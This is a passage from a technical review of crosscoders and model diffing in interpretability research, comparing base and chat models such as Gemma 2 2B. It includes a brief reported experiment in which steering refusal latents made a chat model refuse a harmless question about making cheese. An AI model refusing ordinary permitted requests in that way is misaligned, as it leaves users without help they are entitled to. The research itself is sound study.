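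Their remedy for the separate weights is low-rank tensor factorisation. The encoder matrices of all layers form a three-dimensional table, in which the entry $E_{j,i,\ell}$ connects coordinate $j$ of layer $\ell$ to latent $i$. A plain crosscoder learns every entry separately. The factorised version computes each entry from three smaller matrices:

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}(A_j B_i C_\ell).$$

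Each coordinate $j$ has a matrix $A_j$, each latent $i$ has a matrix $B_i$, and each layer $\ell$ has a matrix $C_\ell$. The trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. All latents share $C_9$, so updating it changes how every latent reads from layer 9, while updating $B_i$ changes latent $i$ at every layer. The decoder has a similar factorisation with its own matrices.

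This restricts the latents less than the term "low-rank" suggests, because Demou and colleagues gave the factorised crosscoder as many parameters as the plain one. For Gemma 2 2B, each $B_i$ contains $545 \times 32 = 17{,}440$ numbers, while a latent's encoder vectors in a plain crosscoder contain $8 \times 2{,}304 = 18{,}432$. A latent therefore has almost as much freedom as in a plain crosscoder, and any benefit probably comes from how the shared matrices affect training. The tests on Pythia-410M are consistent with this, since smaller matrices, which restrict the latents more, gave worse reconstruction and probing scores.

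To make latents read from more layers, Demou and colleagues randomly masked the encoder's input during training. Each of a token's eight layer vectors had a 5 per cent chance of being replaced by zeros, so about a third of tokens lost at least one. The decoder still had to reconstruct all eight original vectors.

This favours spreading. Suppose a latent's value should be 1, leaving aside the firing threshold. If it reads from a single layer, its value falls to 0 on 5 per cent of tokens, and the reconstruction loses its contribution at all eight layers. The average squared shortfall is 0.05. If it reads one eighth of its value from each layer, losing one layer lowers the value only to 0.875, and the average squared shortfall is about 0.008.

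On Pythia-410M, functional coherence stayed near 2 with either masking or shared factors alone and roughly doubled with both. Demou and colleagues explain that masking a plain crosscoder only adjusts weights at layers a latent already uses, whereas shared factors let the latent extend to new layers. This explanation seems incomplete, because training can also add weight at an unused layer in a plain crosscoder. The gradient for a latent's encoder vector at each layer is that layer's activation vector times a factor common to all layers.

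Masking also trains the crosscoder on the operation that functional coherence measures. A higher score therefore shows that the training worked as intended, but judging whether the latents are better requires other evidence.

### Reconstruction and probing

The main comparison covered four language models and used the same dictionary size and sparsity for every crosscoder. Besides reconstruction error, Demou and colleagues measured how well a single latent could classify texts. For each of six tasks, including identifying the language of a text or the topic of a news story, they chose the latent that best separated the classes on training examples and calculated its F1 score on new ones. Each cell below gives the mean squared reconstruction error, followed by the average F1 score in per cent:

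| Model | Separate SAEs | Plain crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.53; 65.7 | 0.64; 67.6 | 0.32; 78.3 | 0.33; 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03; 65.0 | 0.05; 47.4 | 0.03; 74.3 | 0.03; 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.22; 64.6 | 0.31; 47.0 | 0.22; 78.4 | 0.23; 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.58; 64.8 | 3.29; 51.2 | 2.03; 81.9 | 2.07; 73.0 |

Factorisation without masking gave the best F1 score in every model. On Pythia-410M, it raised F1 by 27 points while functional coherence stayed at about 2. Adding masking roughly doubled coherence and lowered F1 by 6 points. The improvement in text classification therefore does not come from latents reading from more layers. In additional tests on Pythia-410M, stronger masking lowered F1 by up to 14 points and raised coherence further, to about 4 when each layer had a 10 per cent chance of being masked.

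GPT-2 small is an exception to the abstract's claim that plain crosscoders have lower F1 scores than separate SAEs. The plain crosscoder's advantage there came mostly from language identification, where it scored 85.0 and the SAEs scored 67.4. The SAEs did better on four of the other five tasks.

On Gemma 2 2B, separate SAEs remained the most accurate at reconstruction. The factorised crosscoder reduced the plain crosscoder's error by more than a third, but its error was still 28 per cent higher than the SAEs'.

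With only one training run per variant, small differences such as the 2 points on GPT-2 small could be due to chance, though a gain of 27 points is less likely to be. However, all crosscoders used the same optimiser settings, and a plain crosscoder might do better with settings chosen for it. The masked version's advantage over separate SAEs also depends on the factorisation. With a simpler, single-rank factorisation, masked crosscoders scored only about 1 point higher than the SAEs on the three larger models.

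They also report that factorisation increased the Wasserstein distance between a latent's activations on the two classes, often by a factor of ten or more. This distance is the average amount by which one set of values must move to match the other, so it depends on the scale of the activations. The crosscoders did not fix the length of their decoder vectors, so doubling a latent's activations and halving its decoder vectors would double the distance without changing the reconstruction. This rescaling would not affect the F1 comparison.

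### Semantic and surface latents

Demou and colleagues suggest that latents with high functional coherence represent meanings, while those with low functional coherence respond to surface patterns. In the masked crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for verbs of advocacy, such as "lobbying" and "pleaded", had a functional coherence of 7.1, and one for US states and cities scored 6.9. Latents for digits and for closing braces both scored 1.0. The ten examples they list all had a norm coherence between 5.5 and 7.4, so that measure did not separate the two groups.

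These examples come from the two ends of the range, so they do not show how strong the relationship is across the dictionary. To count more latents, Demou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate each one from 0 to 1 for shared meaning and for shared surface form, based on the tokens that activated it most. They counted a latent as semantic if it scored above 0.7 for meaning and below 0.3 for form, and as surface if the reverse was true.

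| Model | Semantic, plain | Semantic, factorised and masked | Surface, plain | Surface, factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 160 | 2,045 | 2,948 | 5,934 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 1,324 | 3,184 | 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 1,195 | 8,693 | 8,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 3,319 | 6,624 | 4,153 |

The number of semantic latents rose by a factor of 3 to 13, partly because more latents showed any clear pattern. In GPT-2 small, 3,108 of the plain crosscoder's 16,384 latents received either label, compared with 7,979 after the changes. The semantic share of the labelled latents also rose, from 5 to 26 per cent.

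The counts compare the plain crosscoder with one that uses both factorisation and masking, so they do not isolate the effect of masking. Counts for the factorised crosscoder without masking would test the proposed link between coherence and meaning much more directly. Demou and colleagues also caution that GPT-4o-mini does not always reliably distinguish a shared meaning from a shared grammatical role.

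### Reading from one layer, writing to many

A feature that persists through eight layers can be read from any one of them. If the activation vectors at layers 10 and 11 are identical, a latent could read from layer 10 with encoder vector $e$, from layer 11 with $e$, or from both with $e/2$ each. All three encoders give the same value for every token, so the latents have the same reconstruction, interpretation and F1 score, but their functional coherence is 1, 1 and 2 respectively.

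Neighbouring layers are similar rather than identical, but the example still explains how probing and functional coherence can give different results. Low functional coherence shows that the encoder reads from few layers, but it is not evidence that the feature is absent from the others.

The score is always 1 in weakly causal crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders because each latent reads from only one layer, even if it writes to many. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured the share of each latent's decoder norm that belonged to layers after the one the latent read from, using public cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The share was generally above 0.8, except for latents whose encoder vectors resembled the input weights of an MLP neuron. In late layers, a distinct group of these latents had a share of about 0.5.

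A share of 0.8 is unremarkable for a latent that reads from an early layer. A latent that reads from the fourth of 16 layers and has equally long decoder vectors at that layer and the 12 after it has a share of at least 0.92.

A cross-layer feature can write to a later layer even if the network has no direct path to it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small Boolean model whose circuit is known. If feature A activates feature B at the next layer, and B activates C at the layer after that, a cross-layer transcoder can write A's eventual effect straight to the last layer and leave out B. The prediction remains correct, and because one fewer latent is active, the sparsity penalty can favour this shortcut. The paper also found preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes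 implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

### How the removal test can mislead

Functional coherence will also be too high for latents that are usually active just above their threshold, because removing even a minor layer can switch them off. Suppose three layers contribute 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 to a latent, giving it a value of 1.3. With a threshold of 0.3, removing the layers one at a time lowers the value by 69, 15 and 15 per cent, and the functional coherence is 1.44. With a threshold of 1.15, removing any one layer switches the latent off, so each removal lowers the value by 100 per cent and the score is 3, although the first layer still supplies most of the input. Calculating the score from the encoder's output before the threshold is applied avoids this.

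Averaging over tokens can have a similar effect. If a latent depends entirely on layer 9 for half its tokens and entirely on layer 12 for the other half, both average changes are 0.5 and the score is 2, even though the latent never draws on two layers at once. Lawson and colleagues found a comparable difference between single tokens and many tokens in their multi-layer SAEs. Calculating the score for each token and then averaging would distinguish this latent from one that draws on both layers at once.

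Replacing a layer with zeros also removes its average activation vector. If the layer just adds 0.5 to a latent on every token, it acts as a bias with no information about the current token, but zeroing the layer still changes the latent's value. Replacing the layer with its average vector, or with its vector from an unrelated token, is a fairer test.

The formula also needs care because Demou and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-8}$. If a layer normally suppresses a latent, removing the layer can switch the latent on. A change from 0 to 0.5 then counts as a relative change of 50 million. In an average over all 10 million test tokens, that one token would add 5 to the layer's score, more than all the ordinary changes together. The average should include only tokens on which the latent is active before the layer is removed.

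### Measuring presence separately

One can find out where a feature is present by training a separate linear probe on each layer's activations to predict the feature, and another on all layers together. One should test the probes on new tokens and compare them with probes trained on shuffled labels.

| Single-layer probes | Probe on all layers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate at one layer only | Hardly better than the best layer | The feature is local |
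| Accurate at many layers | Hardly better than the best layer | The feature persists |
| Weak at every layer | Accurate | Several layers represent the feature jointly |

The third pattern would be evidence for cross-layer superposition, but high functional coherence does not establish it. For example, the latent for US states and cities reads from almost all eight layers, but one layer is very likely enough to detect a state's name.

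To detect a jointly represented feature, the probes' labels must come from a source other than the latent, such as a list of state names. If the probes predict the latent's own value, a probe on all layers can simply copy the encoder, and so can a single-layer probe if the latent reads from only that layer. The latent's value is still a useful label for probing layers it doesn't read from.

Multi-layer SAEs give a rougher test of whether a feature is present at a given layer than training a new probe at each layer. They can miss a feature whose direction changes across layers, while separate probes can still detect it. Latent scaling, a regression test developed for crosscoders that compare two models, could also be adapted to layers.

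A probe can still succeed because of a different feature that occurs on the same tokens. To test whether the network carries a feature forward, one can subtract the latent's contribution at layer 9, run the next layer, and check whether the latent's contribution at layer 10 disappears. If the crosscoder has merged two features, removing the first may leave much of the second intact.

### Compact proofs and interactions between latents

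If one code describes a token at every layer, running a layer on its reconstructed input should give roughly its reconstructed output. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses this idea to outline a compact proof, which guarantees a bound on a model's loss with less computation than running the model on every example. A better understanding of the model should make the proof shorter or the bound tighter.

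Let $f_\ell$ be the computation of layer $\ell$ and $\varepsilon_{\ell-1}$ a limit on the reconstruction error one layer earlier. Let $K_\ell$ be the largest factor by which the layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Then

$$\|x_\ell - D_\ell z\| \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \|f_\ell(D_{\ell-1}z) - D_\ell z\|.$$

The last term is the error in the step from one reconstruction to the next. The proof limits this error with little computation by approximating what the layer does to each latent separately. The remaining error comes from latents acting together.

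In an MLP, the proof treats each neuron as if only the latent with the largest contribution affected it. Every other active latent $j$ then counts as an interaction of size

$$\frac{\|w_k^{\text{out}}\|}{N_\ell}\,\big|z_j\,(w_k^{\text{in}} \cdot d_{\ell-1,j})\big|,$$

where $w_k^{\text{in}}$ and $w_k^{\text{out}}$ are the input and output weights of neuron $k$, and $N_\ell$ adjusts for the scale of the layer.

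This is an upper limit on the error, and it can be positive even when two latents do not interact. Suppose they contribute 3 and 2 to a ReLU neuron with no bias. The output is 5, the sum of their separate effects, but the measure still gives an interaction of 2 before scaling. If the contributions are 3 and −2, the output is 1, while the separate effects sum to 3, so the latents do interact. The paper also used a Shapley–Taylor index, which subtracts the separate effects. Removing latents according to either measure gave qualitatively similar results, but the index takes exponentially more computation to calculate exactly.

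The proof gives a useful error limit for a single MLP but not yet for a whole model. Errors can grow quickly from layer to layer. If $K_\ell$ were 2 at each of ten layers, the limit would allow an initial error to grow by a factor of about 1,000. The paper has only an initial analysis of attention and none of layer normalisation.

The measure has more immediate uses in training and in grouping latents. As a training penalty, it concentrated each neuron's input on one latent, and the latents remained about as interpretable. GPT-4o's explanations correctly identified 88 per cent of activating examples with the penalty and 90 per cent without it. The paper also grouped 1,536 latents into 73 clusters by their interactions. Given sample explanations from a cluster, GPT-4o picked out another member from five candidates 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

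### Latents that concentrate in one residual stream

Some newer transformers have several residual streams instead of one. In models with hyper-connections, each attention or MLP block reads a weighted mixture of the streams and writes its output back to them with different weights. Another matrix mixes the streams with one another. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) examines whether four streams that start as identical copies develop separate roles.

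Crosscoders were trained at six layers of a 12-layer language model, each with the four streams at one layer as its signal group. Each latent was assigned to the stream where its decoder norm was largest. One stream had most of the latents in the earliest layers, and another had most of them from layer 4 onwards. This second stream also supplied most of the input to later blocks, received most of their output and had the largest activation norms.

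The agreement between these measurements makes the result more convincing than decoder norms alone would, but the measurements are not fully independent. Suppose all four streams contain the same information, but one has activation vectors three times as long. Without normalisation, its decoder vectors will also be three times as long. Assigning each latent to the stream with the largest norm will then give that stream every latent and make the others appear empty, even though the norms 3, 1, 1 and 1 have a norm coherence of 2. Even with normalisation, the assignment would not show which streams the encoder reads from.

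A test without crosscoders gives stronger evidence that the model makes little use of exchange between streams. Alimaskina and colleagues trained models in which only every sixth mixing matrix let the streams exchange information. On held-out text from the training source, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 26.22 to 25.93 in the 12-layer model and stayed almost the same in a 24-layer model. But on a different text collection, the 24-layer model's perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15.

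The imbalance also appeared in models with 2, 8 and 16 streams, though it was weaker with more streams. Giving the four streams slightly different scales at the start made their norms more even and lowered the 12-layer model's perplexity to 25.65. Alimaskina and colleagues take this as a sign that starting from identical copies contributes to the collapse.

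## Checking whether a feature assigned to one model is absent from the other

Researchers also use decoder norms to find out what fine-tuning adds to a model. They train a crosscoder on a signal group with two members, a token's activation vector in the base model and its vector at the same layer of the fine-tuned model. If a latent has a decoder vector only for the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning appears to have created the feature. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. It is attractive for safety work because fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than the original training did, so reviewing the changes should take less work than analysing the whole model.

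### Three clusters of decoder norms

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, calculate the relative decoder norm of latent $i$ as

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|_2 - \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|_2}{\max\big(\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|_2,\, \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|_2\big)}\right).$$

The result is 0 for a latent that writes only to the base model, 0.5 for one whose two decoder vectors are equally long, and 1 for one that writes only to the chat model. Latents from 0 to 0.1 count as base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and those from 0.9 to 1 as chat-only. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base decoder vector up to one fifth as long as its chat decoder vector.

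These cut-offs apply only to this formula. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead uses each model's share of the total decoder norm. A latent with decoder norms of 1 and 0.2 has a value of 0.9 under this formula and 0.83 as a share of the total.

Lindsey and colleagues used relative norms to compare the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model. Their crosscoder's million latents fell into three obvious clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each model. The clusters looked like a discovery because training didn't specify which latents to share, and a decoder vector can have any length. Their contents also made sense. Some base-only latents represented conversations between a human and an assistant that conflict with how Claude is trained to behave. In the shared cluster, a latent's two decoder vectors nearly always pointed in similar directions.

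*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) found the same clusters when comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. About 225 of the crosscoder's 16,384 latents were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. However, Lindsey and colleagues could not immediately interpret most of the latents exclusive to one model, and Kissane and colleagues often found base-specific latents hard to understand at a glance.

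### How the penalty removes a real decoder

Both crosscoders used an L1 penalty weighted by the sum of the decoder norms. As the two-layer example showed, this penalty removes a decoder whose feature is weak. In what Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage, a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, and training reduces its base decoder vector to zero. The base model's share of the concept then becomes part of the reconstruction error.

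The label can be wrong even when the penalty hasn't shrunk the decoder vector to zero. With the settings of the two-layer example, the penalty shortens every decoder vector by 0.2. If a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, its decoder norms become 0.8 and 0.1, and its relative norm is 0.94, which makes it chat-only. The true strengths would give a relative norm of 0.85, which falls outside the ranges for all three labels. Concepts whose base strength is below 0.2 all get a relative norm of exactly 1, so the penalty can create a cluster there even if the true strengths vary smoothly.

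### One concept stored as two exclusive latents

The other failure, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent such a concept with one shared latent or with two exclusive ones that are active on the same tokens. If all the latents have a value of 1, the costs are:

| Representation | L1 penalty | Places used under TopK |
|---|---|---|
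| One shared latent with decoder norms (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Two exclusive latents with decoder norms (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |

A shared latent and separate latents for each model reconstruct the activations equally well. As with two layers, L1 training therefore favors the shared latent only when the dictionary has too few latents.

That preference can reverse when the two models use the concept on partly different inputs. Minder and colleagues consider a concept that is present in both models on some tokens, only in the chat model on others, and only in the base model on the rest. The clearest account has three latents, one for each case. But two exclusive latents are enough if each is active whenever its model uses the concept. For each kind of token, the table gives the L1 penalty followed by the number of active latents:

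| Where the concept is present | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 2; 1 | 2; 2 |
| Chat model only | 1; 1 | 1; 1 |
| Base model only | 1; 1 | 1; 1 |

The L1 loss is the same for both accounts, but the second uses two latents instead of three. When dictionary space is limited, L1 training will therefore tend to produce the second, misleading account. BatchTopK gives an incentive to use three latents, since this leaves more of the $k$ slots free on tokens where both models use the concept, but the dictionary still needs room for the third latent.

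To look for decoupled concepts, Minder and colleagues compared the chat decoder vectors of chat-only latents with the base decoder vectors of base-only latents. In an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, 109 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some of these pairs were often active together, as expected under decoupling. About 60 per cent were active mainly on different inputs, which suggests that the two models represent the concept the same way but use it in different contexts. The search would miss concepts that the base model reconstructs from several latents. *SAE on activation differences* (2025) also describes the distinction between exclusive and shared latents as blurry, because latents exclusive to one model often resemble those exclusive to the other.

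### Latent scaling

Latent scaling tests a chat-only label by measuring how much of the latent's chat direction is present in the base model's activations. For a latent with values $z_t$ on tokens $t$ and chat decoder vector $d$, the procedure is:

1. Find the multiple $\beta^{\text{base}}$ of the latent's contribution that best fits the base activations $x_t^{\text{base}}$, by minimising $\sum_t \|\beta z_t d - x_t^{\text{base}}\|_2^2$.
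2. Do the same for the chat activations to get $\beta^{\text{chat}}$, and calculate the ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}} / \beta^{\text{chat}}$.
3. Repeat both fits with each model's reconstruction in place of its activations. This gives the reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$, which is high if other latents already reconstruct the concept in the base model.
4. Repeat them with what remains of each model's activations after subtracting the bias and the contributions of all other latents. This gives the error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$, which is high if the base decoder should have represented the concept but does not.

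Step 4 leaves the latent under test out of both models' reconstructions. Otherwise, a latent that reconstructs its concept well in the chat model would leave nothing of that concept in the chat error to compare with the base error.

The fit has only one unknown, so it needs no iterative training. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_t z_t\,(d \cdot x_t)}{\|d\|_2^2 \sum_t z_t^2}.$$

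Minder and colleagues explain the coefficient with a simple case in which the latent is either 0 or 1 and $d$ has length 1. If the concept has strength $\alpha$ whenever it is present, and nothing else contributes along $d$, then $\beta$ is $\alpha$ times the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active. A base coefficient of 0.5 can therefore mean that, when the latent is active, the base model always has the concept at half strength or has it at full strength half the time.

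For a case with varying strengths, suppose that a chat-only latent has the values 1, 2 and 2 on three tokens, is zero elsewhere, and has a base decoder vector of zero. Along its chat direction, which has length 1, the chat activations measure 1, 2 and 2 and the base activations measure 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3. The coefficients are

$$\beta^{\text{chat}} = \frac{1 + 4 + 4}{9} = 1, \qquad \beta^{\text{base}} = \frac{0.8 + 2.0 + 2.6}{9} = 0.6.$$

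The ratio of 0.6 means that the base model contains much of what the latent represents. If the chat reconstruction is exact and no other chat latent writes along this direction, the other two ratios show why the label is wrong:

| What the other latents reconstruct in the base model | Reconstruction ratio | Error ratio | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 | 0 | 0.6 | Complete shrinkage |
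| All of it | 0.6 | 0 | Latent decoupling |
| Half of it on each token | 0.3 | 0.3 | Both |

When the base decoder vector is zero, the base model's reconstruction and error add up to its activations, so their coefficients add up to $\beta^{\text{base}}$.

Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. These limits are fairly generous. In the example, a latent with ratios of 0.45 and 0.15 would pass, even though the base activations contain it at 60 per cent of its strength in the chat model. A better method, which they also use, is to compare a latent's ratios with those of shared latents from the same crosscoder.

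### L1 and BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the 26-layer base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100, and the training text came from web pages and chats. BatchTopK explained slightly more of the variance on new data, 87.6 per cent compared with 84.6. The labels were very different:

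| Label | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Latent scaling showed that most of the additional chat-only latents under L1 were mislabelled. Of the 3,176 chat-only latents under L1, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6, which Minder and colleagues count as a false label, so 1,044 passed. Under BatchTopK, 133 of the 134 passed. Most of the L1 latents also failed the stricter pair of limits. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, while those of the BatchTopK latents were close to zero. In the L1 crosscoder, more frequently active latents also tended to have higher error ratios, so the chat-only label is especially doubtful for frequently active latents.

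BatchTopK leads to a different kind of labelling error. It had 301 latents with ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 under L1, but only 134 latents met the chat-only cut-off. At least 167 latents that were largely specific to the chat model therefore missed the label because their base decoder vectors were too long, as expected from a rule that keeps weak decoders.

The formula for the best decoder vector under TopK also helps to explain why relative norms are more reliable there. For an independent latent, the formula is a regression of the base activations on the latent's value. Latent scaling performs the same regression but restricts the result to the direction of the chat decoder vector. If the two decoder vectors of such a latent are parallel and the base one is one fifth as long, latent scaling also gives a ratio of 0.2. Real latents are correlated, so the two measures can differ. One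 BatchTopK latent, which responds to questions about the model's own experiences and preferences, has a base decoder vector only 16 per cent as long as its chat decoder vector, but its reconstruction ratio is 0.43.

Under L1, the two measures can disagree much more. One latent, which is active when the model needs to reinterpret or clarify a request, ranked 3,143rd of the 3,176 chat-only latents by relative norm but 54th by error ratio. Another, which is active for complex ethical questions, had a higher relative norm (0.96 compared with 0.90) but failed the reconstruction limit with a ratio of 0.59.

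The contrast between the two sparsity rules also held for four other pairs of models. In the last two rows, the starting point was already a fine-tuned model, and the further training concerned only medicine or reasoning:

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents, share false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents, share false |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176; 67% | 134; 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442; 50% | 97; 13% |
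| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844; 58% | 17; 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246; 96% | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59; 98% | 0 |

The narrower training may have added features even where no latent met the relative-norm cut-off. In the medical comparison, no BatchTopK latent met it, but 13 had ratios below 0.2.

BatchTopK's bias towards widely shared latents applies to models as well as layers. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model can displace an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the largest latents for each model separately. This produced more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but did not increase the number of latents that passed the tests. Another approach reserves part of the dictionary for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found that latents from these reserved parts were more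 exclusive than the latents with the most extreme relative norms in a standard crosscoder.

### Do the labelled latents account for the chat model's behaviour?

A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting what the model does. To measure the effect of a chosen set of latents, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added those latents' chat-decoder contributions, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A lower divergence means that the added latents account for more of the difference between the models.

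They ranked the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, then compared the top half of each ranking with the bottom half. The models differ most at the start of a response. For the nine tokens after the first, the top half of the BatchTopK latents by relative norm reduced the divergence by 50 per cent, and the bottom half reduced it by 6 per cent. When the L1 latents were ranked by relative norm, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. When they were ranked by latent scaling instead, the top half nearly matched that of BatchTopK over these tokens.

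This supports latent scaling as a way to find the important latents in an L1 crosscoder. It is weaker evidence for the BatchTopK labels, because only 134 of the 1,588 latents in the top half were chat-only.

The test also shows that both crosscoders miss some of what fine-tuning changed. Using all its latents, each crosscoder reduced the divergence by 78 per cent over the early tokens and 59 per cent over full responses. Over full responses, the reconstruction error reduced it slightly more than the latents did. A concept that fine-tuning added may therefore have no latent, so finding no exclusive latent for a behaviour is poor evidence that fine-tuning left the behaviour unchanged.

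Much of the difference between the chat and base models occurs at the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. About 40 per cent of the BatchTopK chat-only latents were active mainly on these markers. Using the chat model's activations only at the markers, and the base model's everywhere else, worked as well as or slightly better than adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.

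### Interpretability of the labelled latents

Under L1, latents with low ratios also tended to have clearer meanings. Minder and colleagues had a language model explain each latent from texts that activated it, then tested whether the explanation could be used to tell new activating texts from others with similar content. Among the L1 chat-only latents, those most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored much lower. The least affected scored about as well as the BatchTopK latents, whose scores did not depend on their ratios.

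This probably explains some of the confusing exclusive latents in earlier work. Many of the BatchTopK exclusive latents have specific meanings. The latent for questions about the model's own experiences reached an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". Others respond to false statements by the user, requests for a summary, or different reasons to refuse a request.

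Minder and colleagues also added two of the refusal latents to the chat model's activations while it answered a harmless question about making cheese. The model first refused because the process was complex and required safety precautions when they added the latent for harmful instructions, and it began with a warning about harmful generalisations when they added the one for stereotypes. Both responses then discussed cheese-making. The latents influence the kind of refusal, at least at the strengths in these two examples.

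### The same errors in an independent crosscoder

Minder and colleagues repeated the ratio analysis on the crosscoder of Kissane and colleagues, which used the same two Gemma models and the same point in the network. With the cut-offs above, this crosscoder had 265 chat-only, 98 base-only, 14,652 shared and 1,369 unlabelled latents. Of the chat-only latents, 17.7 per cent had reconstruction ratios within the central 95 per cent of the range for shared latents. Their error ratios were even higher than those in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, which suggests that complete shrinkage affected many of them. Some were still clearly specific to the chat model.

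The agreement makes it unlikely that the errors come from one training setup, although both crosscoders used the L1 penalty. Kissane and colleagues may have found fewer chat-only latents because their dictionary was less than a quarter as large and because their crosscoder never received the markers in Gemma's official chat format, on which many chat-specific latents are active. They did not use that format because it often breaks the base model.

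### Latent scaling without a crosscoder

Latent scaling needs only a latent's values, a direction, and the activations of both models, so it also works with an ordinary SAE. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), a later post from the same project, applied it to a BatchTopK SAE trained on the chat model alone and to one trained on the difference between the chat and base activations. Both SAEs had many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder.

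The SAE trained on the difference also accounted for more of the behaviour, as its reconstruction reduced the divergence between the models' predictions by 88 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for the crosscoder. This is an advantage for someone who only wants to know what changed, but it does not describe what stayed the same. If fine-tuning makes the chat model use an old concept in new contexts, an SAE trained on that model may represent both uses with one latent, and the ratio will not show the change.

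### What a ratio cannot settle

A ratio above zero does not prove that the base model has the concept. Suppose fine-tuning adds a refusal feature that is always active together with an older feature for harmful topics. Both have strength 1, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The older feature alone then gives the base activations a projection of 0.5 onto the refusal direction, while the chat activations have a projection of 1.5. The ratio is 0.33, even though the base model has no refusal feature.

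The average activation can have a similar effect because the regression has no constant term. If every base and chat activation contains 0.3 along a new latent's direction, and the latent adds 1 in the chat model, the ratio is 0.3/1.3 = 0.23. Subtracting each model's average activation before the regression mostly removes this effect for latents that are rarely active.

A ratio of zero can be misleading in the opposite way, because the base model may represent the same concept along a different direction. If fine-tuning turns a concept's direction by 90 degrees, measuring along the chat model's direction will detect none of it in the base model. Smaller changes are common. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, 39 per cent of shared latents had a cosine similarity of 0.9 or less between their base and chat decoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues also found a few thousand shared latents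 with very low or negative similarity, which they suspected were old concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way.

When two models represent the same concept in different directions, a BatchTopK crosscoder can still learn a shared latent for it, with a long base decoder vector in the base model's direction. If an L1 crosscoder instead splits the concept into two exclusive latents with different directions, neither latent scaling nor a search for similar decoder vectors will show that they represent the same concept. A linear probe that predicts the latent's value from the base activations is a more sensitive check because it can use any direction, but, as in comparisons between layers, it may be detecting a different feature.

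Latent scaling also cannot distinguish a new concept from a new use of an old one. Tokens on which the latent is inactive contribute nothing to the regression, so the ratio is still zero if the base model uses the same direction only on those tokens. Minder and colleagues consider this a significant limitation of crosscoders in general. One can look for such cases by measuring the base model's activations along the latent's chat direction on all tokens and reading the texts where they are largest.

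## Reserving parts of the dictionary for shared and for exclusive features

Latent scaling can correct a mistaken exclusive label after training, but it cannot recover a difference between the models that no latent represents. Such differences are likely to be missed because a joint reconstruction loss favours latents that are useful for both models, and a latent for a rare feature of only one model reduces the error only slightly.

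The exclusive latents that survive are often hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with its fine-tuned version. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. Their explanation is that an exclusive latent has to combine several features to get a place in the dictionary. In synthetic data with 450 true features, a crosscoder with 4,096 latents showed no such difference, but with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were active more often. The smaller dictionary still had more latents than there were features, so features seem to compete for latents even before the latents run out.

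### One common part and two private parts

The remedies divide the dictionary before training. If $z_S$ is the code for shared latents, and $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the codes for latents private to models A and B, the full division is

$$x^A \approx D_S^A z_S + D_P^A z_A, \qquad x^B \approx D_S^B z_S + D_P^B z_B.$$

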